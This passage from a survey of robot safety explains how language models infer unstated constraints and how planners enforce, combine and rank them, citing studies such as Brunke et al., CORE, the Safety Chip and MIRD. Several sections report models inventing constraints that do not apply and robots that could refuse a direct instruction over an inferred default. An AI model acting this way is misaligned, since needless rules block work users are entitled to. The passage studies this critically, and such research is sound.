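A person can also do the second step. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), the user states a constraint and a language model only fits it into a template. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a learned filter that takes the stated constraint as an input, so the robot avoids the named object but may still touch others. Both approaches require the user to remember to mention the laptop.

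### Keeping the cup inside a safe set

Brunke and colleagues built all four steps for a robot arm. The system combines 50 to 200 depth images into a three-dimensional map and labels the objects in it. It then gives GPT-4o a short description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one object from the map. The system queries GPT-4o separately about whether a spatial relation is unsafe, whether the arm should be cautious near that object, and whether the arm may rotate what it holds.

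Suppose GPT-4o answers that a cup of water is unsafe above the laptop. The system fits a smooth shape around the laptop and stretches it upwards beyond the arm's reach. It then assigns each position of the robot's hand a number h, which is positive outside this shape, zero on its surface and negative inside. The safe set contains all positions where h is at least zero.

To keep the hand in the safe set, the system uses h as a control barrier function, which means that it limits how fast h may fall:

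dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. The hand may approach quickly when it is far from the laptop. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at h = 0, h may not decrease any further, so a hand that starts outside the shape stays outside. This applies the requirement G not laptop to continuous motion.

The caution label changes α. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 with caution, so at h = 0.5, h could fall at a rate of 0.25 normally but only about 0.06 with caution.

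The commands may come from a person steering the arm or from a learned policy. The filter runs 45 times a second and replaces each command with the closest one that satisfies all the barrier conditions. A cup of water therefore can't pass over the laptop, even if the operator steers it there, but a dry sponge can. The filter corrects only one command at a time, so the operator or a planner still has to find a way around the laptop.

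The filter limits tilting less strictly. Brunke and colleagues made the rotation limit a soft constraint because a hard one could leave the filter with no permissible command. The soft constraint reduced the median rotation speed by about 75 percent, but it doesn't rule out a spill.

They tested the filter on 40 steered trajectories in three scenes. The table gives the average percentage of time steps that broke at least one constraint, for some of the combinations they tried.

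| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup of water | Books | 70 | 65 | 0 |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59 | 42 | 0 |
| Lit candle | Laptop and books | 65 | 51 | 0 |
| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49 | 31 | 0 |

In a kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. It didn't slow people down in a small user study, where operators moved 132 bottles an hour with it and 120 without it.

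The zeros in the last column show only that the filter enforced the semantic constraints GPT-4o generated for this test. If GPT-4o had omitted the laptop, the arm could have held water above it throughout and still scored zero.

### Finding constraints in camera images

Mobile robots often enter places that nobody has mapped or described for them. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that gives camera images to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures. The model marks regions as safe or unsafe using the relations "on", "near", "around" and "between". For example, the area around a wet-floor sign and the space between traffic cones are unsafe, although nothing physically blocks either. CORE projects these regions onto a map of the floor and enforces them with a control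 barrier function.

In 60 simulated trials, half of which steered the robot towards somewhere it shouldn't go, CORE succeeded 95 percent of the time. A version that received the correct constraints in advance reached 98.3 percent. When a language model wrote the rules before the robot saw the place, its generic rules missed most of the hazards and success fell to 55 percent, barely above the 50 percent for plain obstacle avoidance.

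On a four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in about 87 percent of 30 trials. In both the laboratory and simulation, failures occurred because the vision-language model inferred the wrong constraint or the system put a correct one in the wrong place. None came from the barrier function. In some simulated failures, the model identified the hazard too late to prevent unsafe behaviour. The model took about four seconds to produce each answer.

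### Looking before deciding

Sometimes the right constraint depends on a fact the robot can't yet observe. Brunke and colleagues' query already describes the held object as a cup of water, but an office robot may lack information about whether the mug it is holding is full.

Kwon, Hu and colleagues, in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, let the robot gather the facts it needs itself. Their example is the instruction "clean the surface" on a desk with a model sports car. If someone built the car from Lego and put it on display, the robot should leave it alone, but loose toy bricks belong in a box. GPT-4 receives a list of the objects and asks a follow-up question about each, such as whether the car is made of Lego. It also chooses a camera angle, such as a view from the top to see inside an opaque mug. The robot takes the close-up, a vision-language model answers the question, and the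 process can repeat before GPT-4 decides what to do with each object.

The team tested this on photographs of 70 cluttered surfaces, with a multiple-choice question about each of 308 objects. The full method was on average 12.9 percent more accurate than three simpler versions. Most of that average came from its 27.7 percent advantage over a robot that asked no questions. Its 6 percent advantage over a robot that asked questions but took no close-ups wasn't statistically significant. The evidence for asking questions is therefore much better than the evidence for moving the camera, although close-ups did make more of the questions answerable.

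Even people who could see every photograph often chose a different answer from the majority, and annotators agreed only 67 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, such as how dirty a cup must be before it needs washing. More photographs can't settle questions of taste, and Kwon and colleagues accept that the robot should sometimes ask the user.

*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the instruction doesn't mention that an object isn't ready for use. The microwave may be occupied, the pan may already have been used, or the cloth that should go into the drawer may be dirty. The benchmark, DynAfford, has 57 simulated kitchens and bathrooms, and about half the episodes contain such an obstacle. The robot has to wait or clean something first, so the missing condition adds a step to the task instead of forbidding a route.

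ADAPT is an add-on for existing planners. Before the robot uses a type of object that may be unavailable, a vision-language model compares the current view with one picture of a usable object and one of an unusable object. If the object seems unusable, a language model suggests a remedy, and the robot then returns to its original plan. In one episode, a robot without ADAPT kept trying to use an occupied microwave and failed after 797 steps, while the robot with ADAPT waited and finished in 206 steps.

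In rooms that were not in the training data, ADAPT raised one planner's success rate from 9.3 to 16.2 percent and a stronger planner's from 19.4 to 21.1 percent. A small vision-language model trained on the benchmark's own examples worked better than GPT-4o. In rooms that were in the training data, the stronger planner did slightly worse with GPT-4o than without it.

In another test, limited to unavailable objects, ADAPT raised the stronger planner's success from 6.2 to 27.7 percent. This rise is too large to fit the overall results, so the test probably used a small selection of episodes. A simple rule with access to the simulator's true object states reached 46.2 percent, so much of the remaining difficulty is in recognizing those states, such as a dirty cloth. Chen and colleagues switched ADAPT on only in episodes that had an obstacle, so the main results don't measure how often it would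 detect one where there is none. The paper does describe one such error, caused by a partly hidden object.

### Limiting what the model controls

Putting safety constraints in a robot's instructions made little difference to how often they were violated in *SafeStage* (2026), which tested four policies that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The policies violated a safety condition in 69.7 percent of trials without safety instructions, 68.9 percent with general ones and 71.6 percent with specific ones. The specific instructions also lowered task success from 34 to 22 percent. At least for these policies, this is a good reason to enforce constraints with a separate filter, even though relying on instructions would be simpler.

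*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) separates the two jobs more strictly. Its robot pours liquids and other materials in a kitchen. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reduces the instruction to a symbolic task state that records the source container, the target container, and whether to pour. It never chooses a position or a path. A program rejects requests that name unknown objects or exceed fixed limits, and a motion planner then checks each movement for collisions and reachability. If there are two cups and the user didn't say which one, the system asks, and it stops if the answer doesn't identify one.

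Across four pouring tasks with ten trials each, the system succeeded 72.5 percent of the time. A hand-written script succeeded 50 percent of the time, and a version in which the language model chose the order of the steps succeeded 47.5 percent of the time. The script did slightly better on the easiest task but succeeded only once in ten trials on the hardest. Without the ability to retry, the system's success rate fell to 25 percent.

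This design protects the robot from a model that invents impossible movements, but it wouldn't protect the laptop. A similar task state for the coffee command would contain the mug and the desk, but no entry for things to avoid. A path above the laptop would pass the check because it is free of collisions. Hong and colleagues say that their checks don't predict how the poured material will behave. To handle the coffee command, the task state would need a field for constraints, and a language model would have to fill it in correctly.

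### How often the constraints are wrong

Brunke and colleagues tested this against more than 50 constraints that they had written down as correct. When GPT-4o was asked to list all the constraints for a scene at once, it found 78 percent of them, but only 29 percent of its list was right. When it was asked about each possible constraint separately, it found 99 percent, and 60 percent of its list was right. The second result is somewhat inflated because the team adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

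A large share of the constraints can be invented even when the model misjudges few harmless cases, because harmless cases far outnumber unsafe ones. With thirty objects in an office and twelve spatial relations, there are 360 combinations to check for a full mug. Suppose 20 of these are unsafe and the model finds nearly all of them. If 60 percent of its list is right, the list has about 33 entries, 13 of them wrong, so the model has misjudged only about 4 percent of the 340 harmless combinations. Many of the extra bans will make no difference, but one of them may block the only route to the desk. In one of CORE's laboratory trials, an overcautious constraint stopped the robot from going somewhere safe.

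Other constraints are sensible in general but don't apply to the scene at hand. For example, "Keep liquids away from electronics" doesn't apply to an empty mug. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) has models write general rules from examples of undesirable situations and then amend them automatically. A robot given these rules still has to work out which ones apply to its current situation.

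Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, tested that step with 93 stored rules and 150 new combinations of task and scene. A small trained network, working from a text description of the scene, found 37 percent of the rules that applied. Only 40 percent of the rules it selected were right, and it got the whole set right in 4 of the 150 cases. Choosing the rules whose wording most resembled the task and scene was worse. This method found 24 percent of the rules that applied, 26 percent of the rules it selected were right, and it never got the whole set right.

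Wu and colleagues therefore add an inspector, a vision-language model that examines the plan before the robot acts. In scenes it hadn't seen before, the inspector correctly passed or failed 90 to 98 percent of plans, depending on the model, and recovered about 98 percent of the missing rules. But its complete correction was exactly right for only 35 to 67 percent of the failures it caught. The whole system did not match the inspector's high scores in a small test. It worked through five batches of ten scenes, learning from its corrections, and people judged the final plan safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes per batch.

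To tell whether a model understands when a constraint applies, researchers have to test it on cases where the constraint is absent too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, start from a question that many chatbots got wrong: if the nearest car wash is 50 metres away, should someone with a dirty car go there on foot or drive? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. But a model might also say "drive" out of habit. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. They score a model by its selectivity:

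S = P(cautious choice | constraint applies) − P(cautious choice | constraint absent)

For the coffee robot, the pair would be a full mug and an empty one. A model that always avoids the laptop is right every time with the full mug, but its selectivity is zero.

The ten models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, applied the absent constraint in 12 to 39 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for human raters. All ten made this error more often than they missed a constraint that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it invented one in 18 percent of trials. The main exceptions were conditions that require an object to be present, like the one in the car wash question. The models missed these 27 percent of the time on average. Asking a model to list the necessary preconditions first didn't improve selectivity, and it made GPT-5.4 invent more constraints.

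A separate experiment with seven open-weight models varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted that preference by a roughly constant amount, so it acted as a soft penalty that a short enough distance could outweigh. If a language model treats laptops the same way, a robot that leaves the whole decision to the model might cross the laptop when the detour is long. Asking the model for the constraint separately and enforcing it with a filter avoids this.

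Li and colleagues also had a language model grade answers after telling it which constraint each scenario was about. In cases where the constraint was absent, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. An inspector given a list of rules could make the same mistake and enforce rules that don't apply.

Answers also depend on the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short set of reasoning instructions, and its answers in all 100 trials took into account that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, its answers did so in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 7 of 20 with another. A robot's prompt may also contain a map, a list of skills and a history of earlier tasks, so results from a short test prompt may not apply to the robot.

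Brunke and colleagues ask each question about a spatial relation several times and take the majority answer, which reduces the effect of random variation. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five answers is right 94 percent of the time. But if the prompt lowers the model's accuracy to 40 percent, the vote lowers it further, to 32 percent.

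### What a guarantee covers

The barrier function comes with a proof that a robot's hand that starts in the safe set will stay there. The proof takes the list of constraints as given and assumes that the map is accurate. Brunke and colleagues tested only scenes in which nothing moved except what the robot was carrying. Someone who slides the laptop under the mug can break the rule even if the filter works correctly.

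Hong and colleagues' robot failed in this way in a separate test with fruit. It misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view and hit something, although the planned motion had passed the collision check.

Ravichandran and colleagues include some of this uncertainty in the bound they derive for CORE, which guarantees that at least 90 percent of trips avoid unsafe regions. The bound depends on how reliably the vision-language model detects hazards, which they estimated from 100 images of their own test environments. They also set aside a third of the permitted risk for situations where the model can't recognise the hazard at all. If such situations are more common in a real office than they allowed for, the bound no longer holds.

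None of these guarantees shows that the list of constraints is complete. Even a model with a high detection rate can miss some when many constraints apply. If an office delivery involves 20 constraints and the model finds each with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, it finds all of them 82 percent of the time. At 78 percent each, it finds all of them less than 1 percent of the time. These detection rates are measured against lists that people wrote, so if the researchers also forgot a hazard, the model's failure to find it doesn't count as an omission.

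Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give an example of a hazard that would be easy to overlook. A robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot may recognise both objects and keep its arm well away from the pitcher, yet still pull the pitcher off the table by the cord. A list that pairs the held object with each object nearby might contain "keep the lamp away from the pitcher", but the robot could obey that rule until the cord tightened.

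Enforcing a correct constraint can also cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5 degrees. A coffee robot that never passes over the laptop could still splash it by stopping abruptly beside it.

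Tsai and colleagues recommend that a robot treat an unresolved fact as unknown, not as safe. If it can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle, ask the user or leave the lamp where it is. Wu and colleagues' system similarly calls for human help after three failed inspections. These fallbacks help only if the robot or its inspector suspects a problem. To test whether a robot suspects one, Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same and changing only whether the cord can pull the pitcher, much like Li and colleagues' pairs.

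## How is an inferred default joined to the stated task?

Once a robot has inferred that a full mug should stay away from the laptop, it has to combine that condition with the command it received. In LTL, the simplest way is to join the two formulas with "and", which gives (F desk) and (G not laptop). A trace must satisfy both parts, so adding a default can rule out traces that satisfy F desk, but it can never allow one that violates F desk. This holds for any number of defaults, added in any order.

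A mistaken default can still cause trouble. In a cramped office, every route to the desk may pass over the laptop, so adding G not laptop leaves no acceptable trace. Even when some traces remain, the best of them may be worse in a way that nobody encoded. The planner picks the shortest trace that satisfies the formula. If that detour runs close behind a colleague's chair, the robot carries hot coffee past the colleague's neck, and nothing in the formula counts against this.

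The reassurance also depends on joining the default to the task with "and". *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small language models to translate requirements into formulas. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that requests will not be granted and that some request will be made. For two of five rewordings of the second requirement, one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or". With the same mistake in the coffee example, a robot could satisfy the combined formula by carrying the mug over the laptop or by never leaving the kitchen.

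### Checking that the formulas fit together

A satisfiability check tests whether any trace satisfies a formula. LTLGuard's checker returns such a trace if one exists. Otherwise it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that conflicts on its own. The check found the conflict between the three requirements. It also exposed a translation error in which the model had turned "no request shall be granted" into "no request is ever made", which contradicts the requirement that someone makes a request. But the check can't catch the mistaken "or", since a trace then has to satisfy only one of the formulas.

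The coffee formula passes this check even in the cramped office, because neither formula describes the floor plan. The planner has to add the moves that are physically possible. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) does this for robots and distinguishes two kinds of failure. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot succeed no matter what happens around it, as in the cramped office. It is unrealizable if an event that the specification allows could stop the robot. If the detour goes through a door that a colleague might shut and never reopen, the coffee task is satisfiable but unrealizable.

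Raman and Kress-Gazit give an example of an unrealizable task in which a robot must reach a goal with its camera always on, and must stay out of one room whenever it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can never pass through that room to the goal. Earlier tools identified the whole set of safety rules as the cause. Raman and Kress-Gazit's method finds a minimal core, which leaves out the camera rule because it plays no part in the failure.

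When a check fails, the planner's simplest response is to stop and report the core. It can also add an assumption, such as "someone will open it eventually" if the problem is the door, and that may be enough. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that works out how its surroundings could prevent it from completing the task, derives assumptions that would rule this out, and asks the user to accept or reject them before it tries again.

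The planner can also relax a condition. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a language model decides whether to loosen a drone's time limit or another condition, such as a distance, and an optimiser then calculates the smallest change that makes the flight possible. In the cramped office, the core contains the command, the default and the floor plan, but doesn't show which to relax. To choose, the robot needs a record of which condition the user stated and which it inferred.

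### Assume this unless it contradicts what is known

Suppose a tray is clamped above the laptop, and the user says, "Put it on the laptop tray." The mug cannot be on the tray without being above the laptop, so no trace satisfies both this order and G not laptop. A robot that treated the default as permanent would refuse a direct instruction because of a condition the user never stated.

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, published in a journal in 1980, developed a logic for such cases. He describes default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default rule has a prerequisite, a condition that must be consistent with what is known, and a conclusion:

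(full mug and laptop nearby) : (G not laptop) / (G not laptop)

Under this rule, if the mug is full, a laptop is nearby, and nothing known contradicts G not laptop, the robot may conclude G not laptop. With the original command, the robot adds this condition. If the mug is empty, the prerequisite is false and the rule doesn't apply. The order to use the tray implies that the mug will at some point be above the laptop, which contradicts G not laptop, so the robot drops the default and obeys.

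Dropping the default entirely may remove too much protection, because the robot could then carry the mug over the keyboard on its way somewhere else. A weaker default that allows the mug above the laptop only at the tray would still be consistent with the order and preserve most of the protection. Someone has to write that weaker default, or the robot has to infer it.

A permission is harder to handle than an order. If the user says, "Over the laptop is fine", the robot may still go around it, so the permission doesn't contradict G not laptop and the rule above would keep the default. One solution is to apply the rule only if it is also consistent to assume that the user has not waived the condition. A waiver then blocks the rule without forcing the robot to pass over the laptop.

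Traffic rules often list their exceptions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. Because the exception is written down, one can check whether a particular violation was justified. This approach works better for traffic than for an office, where nobody could list every good reason for carrying a mug above a laptop.

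### When two defaults conflict

Now suppose the office has only two routes to the desk, one over the laptop and one close behind the colleague's chair. The robot has a second default, G not person, which keeps hot drinks away from people. Each default alone is consistent with the command and the floor plan, but the two together are not. If the robot applies the laptop default first, it can't also apply the person default, so it goes behind the chair. If it applies the person default first, it goes over the laptop.

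In default logic, these two completions are called extensions, and both are acceptable. A cautious reasoner keeps only what is true in both, which leaves the route undecided here, while a bolder one picks either extension.

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed preferring the answer that rests on more specific knowledge. For example, a rule that drinks with sealed lids may pass close to people would override the general rule against moving drinks close to people. This works when one rule covers a special case of the other. Laptops are not a special case of people, so here the robot needs a ranking or has to ask the user.

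### Ranking the conditions

Minimum-violation planning is used to find the least bad choice when a robot may have to break a rule. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each formula a reward, which a trace earns if it satisfies that formula. The planner finds the trace with the highest total reward. The motivating example is a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane.

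In the office with two routes, let F desk earn 5 points, G not person 3 and G not laptop 2.

| Plan | F desk | G not person | G not laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go over the laptop | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Go behind the chair | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The robot goes over the laptop. If F desk earned only 1 point, the totals would be 4, 3 and 5, and the robot would stay in the kitchen. So the ranking must include the stated task as well as the defaults. A delivery is worthwhile here only if it earns more than the 2 points the robot loses by crossing the laptop.

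Adding points also lets several minor conditions outweigh a major one. If only the route behind the chair satisfied two more defaults worth 1 point each, it would score 9, and the robot would take the coffee past the colleague. A lexicographic ranking prevents this by comparing plans on the most important condition and moving to the next only if they tie. However, even the slightest violation of the top condition then outweighs all violations of lower-ranked conditions, however serious.

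Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) use such a ranking in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* for a car that must pass a broken-down vehicle. The worst of five candidate paths causes a collision. Another makes the most progress but never returns to its lane, so it comes below a slightly slower path that does. Halder and colleagues prefer a ranking to weights because good weights vary between scenarios and are hard to tune.

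Most planners minimise a single number, and in general no single number reproduces a lexicographic ranking of continuous quantities. Halder and colleagues get around this by rounding each violation to a limited number of levels. In a simplified version for the coffee robot, each violation would get a whole number from 0 to 7:

score = 64 × (person violation) + 8 × (laptop violation) + delay

The smallest person violation adds 64 to the score, while the worst combination of the other two adds 63. Minimising the score therefore respects the ranking, although the planner can't distinguish violations that round to the same level.

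Rulebooks, another framework for ranking rules, don't require an order between every pair. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), one rule may have strict priority over another, or the two may be equally important or incomparable. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines one plan as at least as good as another if, wherever it violates a rule more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. If the laptop and person rules are incomparable, neither route ranks above the other, and the robot again has to choose between two acceptable completions.

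*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) reports a test of minimum-violation planning on an autonomous golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to the correct lane. But someone still has to supply the rules' order of priority. *ScenicRules* (2026) treats its own order of driving rules as only a baseline, because different situations call for different priorities. It adapts the order by swapping groups of rules until it matches people's judgements of example trajectories as closely as possible. An office robot could learn its priorities in a similar way, though it would need people's judgements of cases where its defaults conflict.

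### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that adds constraints, stated by a person in plain English, to a language model's plans. The system translates each constraint separately into linear temporal logic (LTL) and joins the formulas with "and". It then converts the result into an automaton, a network of states that tracks which constraints the robot has met and which it has yet to meet.

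A monitor checks each action that the language model planner proposes. It allows an action only if the action breaks no constraint and leaves some way to satisfy all of them. Otherwise it blocks the action, and a language model explains the violation so that the planner can try again. In one example, a robot had to turn on a coffee machine before picking up a book. The planner first tried to pick up the book, then went to the machine after receiving the explanation. The monitor also rejects an attempt to finish before every obligation is met.

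Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. The room tests involved only rules about the order of visits, and the household tests also involved objects. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that completed the task, followed by the percentage that broke no constraint.

| System | Room tests | Household tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the constraints | 90, 38 | 94, 30 |
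| GPT-4 with the constraints in its prompt | 100, 56 | 100, 56 |
| Safety Chip, translations unchecked | 76, 84 | 88, 94 |
| Safety Chip, translations checked by experts | 98, 100 | 98, 100 |

The perfect safety scores are less surprising given that the monitor used the simulator's exact information about objects and the same kind of automaton both enforced and scored safety. The more useful findings are that enforcement hardly reduced task success when the formulas were correct, and that mistranslated constraints reduced both success and safety.

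On a four-legged robot with up to ten constraints per task, the Safety Chip again broke none and completed 98 percent of the tasks. When the constraints were in the prompt instead, no run with more than five of them was safe. In three further tests where the constraints contradicted the task, the Safety Chip aborted safely, while the other systems tried to finish the task and broke the constraints.

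Aborting is sensible when an instruction conflicts with a hard safety rule that a person has stated. It would be the wrong response to "Put it on the laptop tray" if the instruction conflicted only with an inferred default. The Safety Chip doesn't need to distinguish the two because a person supplies all its constraints. A system that fed inferred defaults into the same monitor would have to label them as defaults and remove any that the user overrides.

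Later work has made the formulas easier to check. LIMP, by Quartey and colleagues, cites the Safety Chip but replaces its expert check with an English description of the planned steps. It succeeded on 79 percent of complex instructions, compared with 38 percent for planners that relied on a language model alone or had one write code. LTLGuard adds the consistency check that would catch contradictory constraints before the robot moves, and returns the conflicting formulas to the model for another attempt.

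### Adding rewards

If the task is a reward, a designer can add the inferred part to the stated part:

r = r(stated) + λ × r(inferred)

The number λ sets how much the inferred reward counts. In the small office from earlier, the short route has 2 steps, one of them above the laptop, and the detour has 5. The stated reward is −1 per step. If the inferred reward is −1 for each step above the laptop, the short route scores −2 − λ and the detour scores −5, so the robot takes the detour only if λ is greater than 3.

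Observing more people doesn't necessarily determine λ. In the models of human choice used here, doubling the reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The evidence can therefore show that people avoid the laptop without showing how many steps of detour one crossing is worth on the scale of the stated reward.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) reports that adding rewards together is common, including in the original work on RLSP. In one of the paper's tests, RLSP inferred a reward of about 0.1 for cakes from a kitchen that contained one, while the hand-written reward for a cake was 1. That ratio is a poor guide to how far the robot should trust either source.

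*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) aims to make the inferred part more reusable by separating the reward for a particular task from a "common-sense" reward that applies to all tasks. Its experiments suggest that learning the common-sense reward requires a variety of tasks. For example, a robot could learn about laptops from people cleaning, tidying and carrying drinks, which would make the goal of any one activity less likely to end up in the general rule. A designer who adds the common-sense reward to a new task still has to choose λ.

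### One model for all the evidence

Jeon and colleagues avoid adding rewards by treating everything a person does as evidence about one underlying reward. Their model, applied earlier to commands and proxy rewards, also covers many other inputs. A user who switches the robot off as the mug nears the laptop has chosen a robot that stands still over one that finishes its route. The model also interprets pushing the arm aside, comparing two routes and leaving a room in a certain state as choices of this kind.

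If the inputs c₁ to cₙ are independent once the true reward r is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Suppose a robot starts out 40 percent confident that there is a laptop penalty. It then sees someone take a detour, which is 3.4 times as likely if the penalty exists as if it doesn't, and finds the laptop dry, which is 2.6 times as likely. Multiplying the odds by both ratios raises them from 0.67 to about 5.9, a probability of 85 percent.

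This calculation has no λ, but each source has its own β, which describes how reliably people choose the better option. In the three-route office, halving β lowers the factor for a trip over the carpet from 3.4 to 2.2. The designer therefore still has to judge how much to trust each source, although experiments on human behaviour could help to estimate β, because it describes how people choose.

The robot can also use the model to choose what to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative input while the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. They suggest that the type of input a person chooses is also evidence. For example, someone who hits the off switch when she could have nudged the arm probably thinks the robot's plan is seriously wrong.

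### When the sources disagree

Multiplying probabilities works badly if one of the models of human behaviour is mistaken. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Inferring her preference from her words and inferring it from her actions will both produce high-confidence answers, at least one of which will be wrong.

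Suppose the laptop penalty is estimated as 0 from one source and 10 from another, each with a standard deviation of 1. The usual Bayesian calculation for normally distributed errors gives a penalty of 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The robot's combined estimate is therefore less uncertain than either original estimate, even though a penalty of 5 is extremely unlikely under both.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), which mixes behaviours instead of reward weights. It works as follows:

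1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trips in which a fraction b follow one input reward and the rest follow the other.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new values of b to obtain a distribution over rewards.

In the small office, the reward without a penalty leads the robot to take the short route, and the reward with a penalty of 10 leads it to take the detour. If b is 0.3 for the short route, the average trip has 4.1 steps, 0.3 of them above the laptop, and MIRD finds a reward that reproduces those averages. Other draws give rewards that make the robot cross the laptop more or less often, so it remains uncertain about the disputed route. The robot delivers the coffee under both input rewards and under every reward in the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that a robot following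 any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two inputs.

MIRD assumes that the right behaviour lies somewhere between the behaviours that the two input rewards produce. In one cooking test, flour could become pasta, or it could become dough for either cake or toast. One input strongly rewarded cake, the other strongly rewarded toast, and both slightly rewarded pasta. The agent tried to avoid actions that would make a possible goal unreachable. With MIRD, it made dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. A variant called MIRD-IF also considers rewards that take some weights from one input and some from the other, so it allowed that both strong rewards might be mistakes. Its agent left the flour alone because pasta might be the right choice.

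MIRD therefore gets more done, while MIRD-IF protects against more kinds of error. The tests used a small grid world whose rules the agent knew. Producing each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, and the designer must also choose how to draw b. Treating both sources equally is reasonable if nothing is known about them, but probably not if one is a clear instruction and the other is a guess based on a laptop being dry.

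### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between sources can also mislead a robot. If a vision system labels laptops as tables, two rewards learned from its data may both lead the robot to carry the mug over the laptop. Every reward in MIRD's distribution will then do the same, because the method treats agreement as a reason for confidence.

Multiplying probabilities has a similar weakness if the sources aren't independent, as with the designer who overlooked laptops in ten offices. Suppose two language models both output "yes" when asked whether the laptop needs protection. Each outputs "yes" with probability 0.8 if the user wants the constraint and 0.2 if she doesn't. One "yes" raises the robot's belief that she wants it from 40 to 73 percent, and two independent ones raise it to 91 percent. If the second model always repeats the first, the belief should stay at 73 percent. If there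 is a 50 percent chance that it repeats the first and it otherwise answers independently, the belief should be 80 percent.

Two models trained on much the same text probably fall between these extremes. A robot that gets both its prior and its constraints from the same language model also risks counting the same evidence twice.

Sometimes the overlap is easy to work out. If the robot has recordings of all 20 trips past the laptop and everyone went around, the laptop would be dry whether or not people cared about it. The dry laptop then adds no evidence beyond the recordings, so the robot should multiply by 1 instead of 2.6. For less obvious overlaps, the robot needs a record of where each default came from, which would also help it decide which one to withdraw when the user objects.

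## Do current AI agents respect constraints nobody stated?

Unlike the methods covered so far, a typical AI agent has no component built to infer a missing condition. It consists of a language model, which works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its calls. When a user leaves out a condition, the agent has to rely on what the model learned in training and what it finds while doing the task. Four benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents do in these cases.

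### Removing the rules from the request

The most direct test is AM-BENCH, the benchmark mentioned earlier that distinguishes goal, context and constraint gaps. Huang and colleagues wrote one complete version of each of its 48 tasks and six incomplete ones, with an ambiguous and a missing form of each gap. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, with three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

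A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent obeyed the constraints in the complete version, including any that the request no longer mentioned. Success requires both. The table gives percentages of runs, averaged over the 20 model-harness pairs. The last column is the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission.

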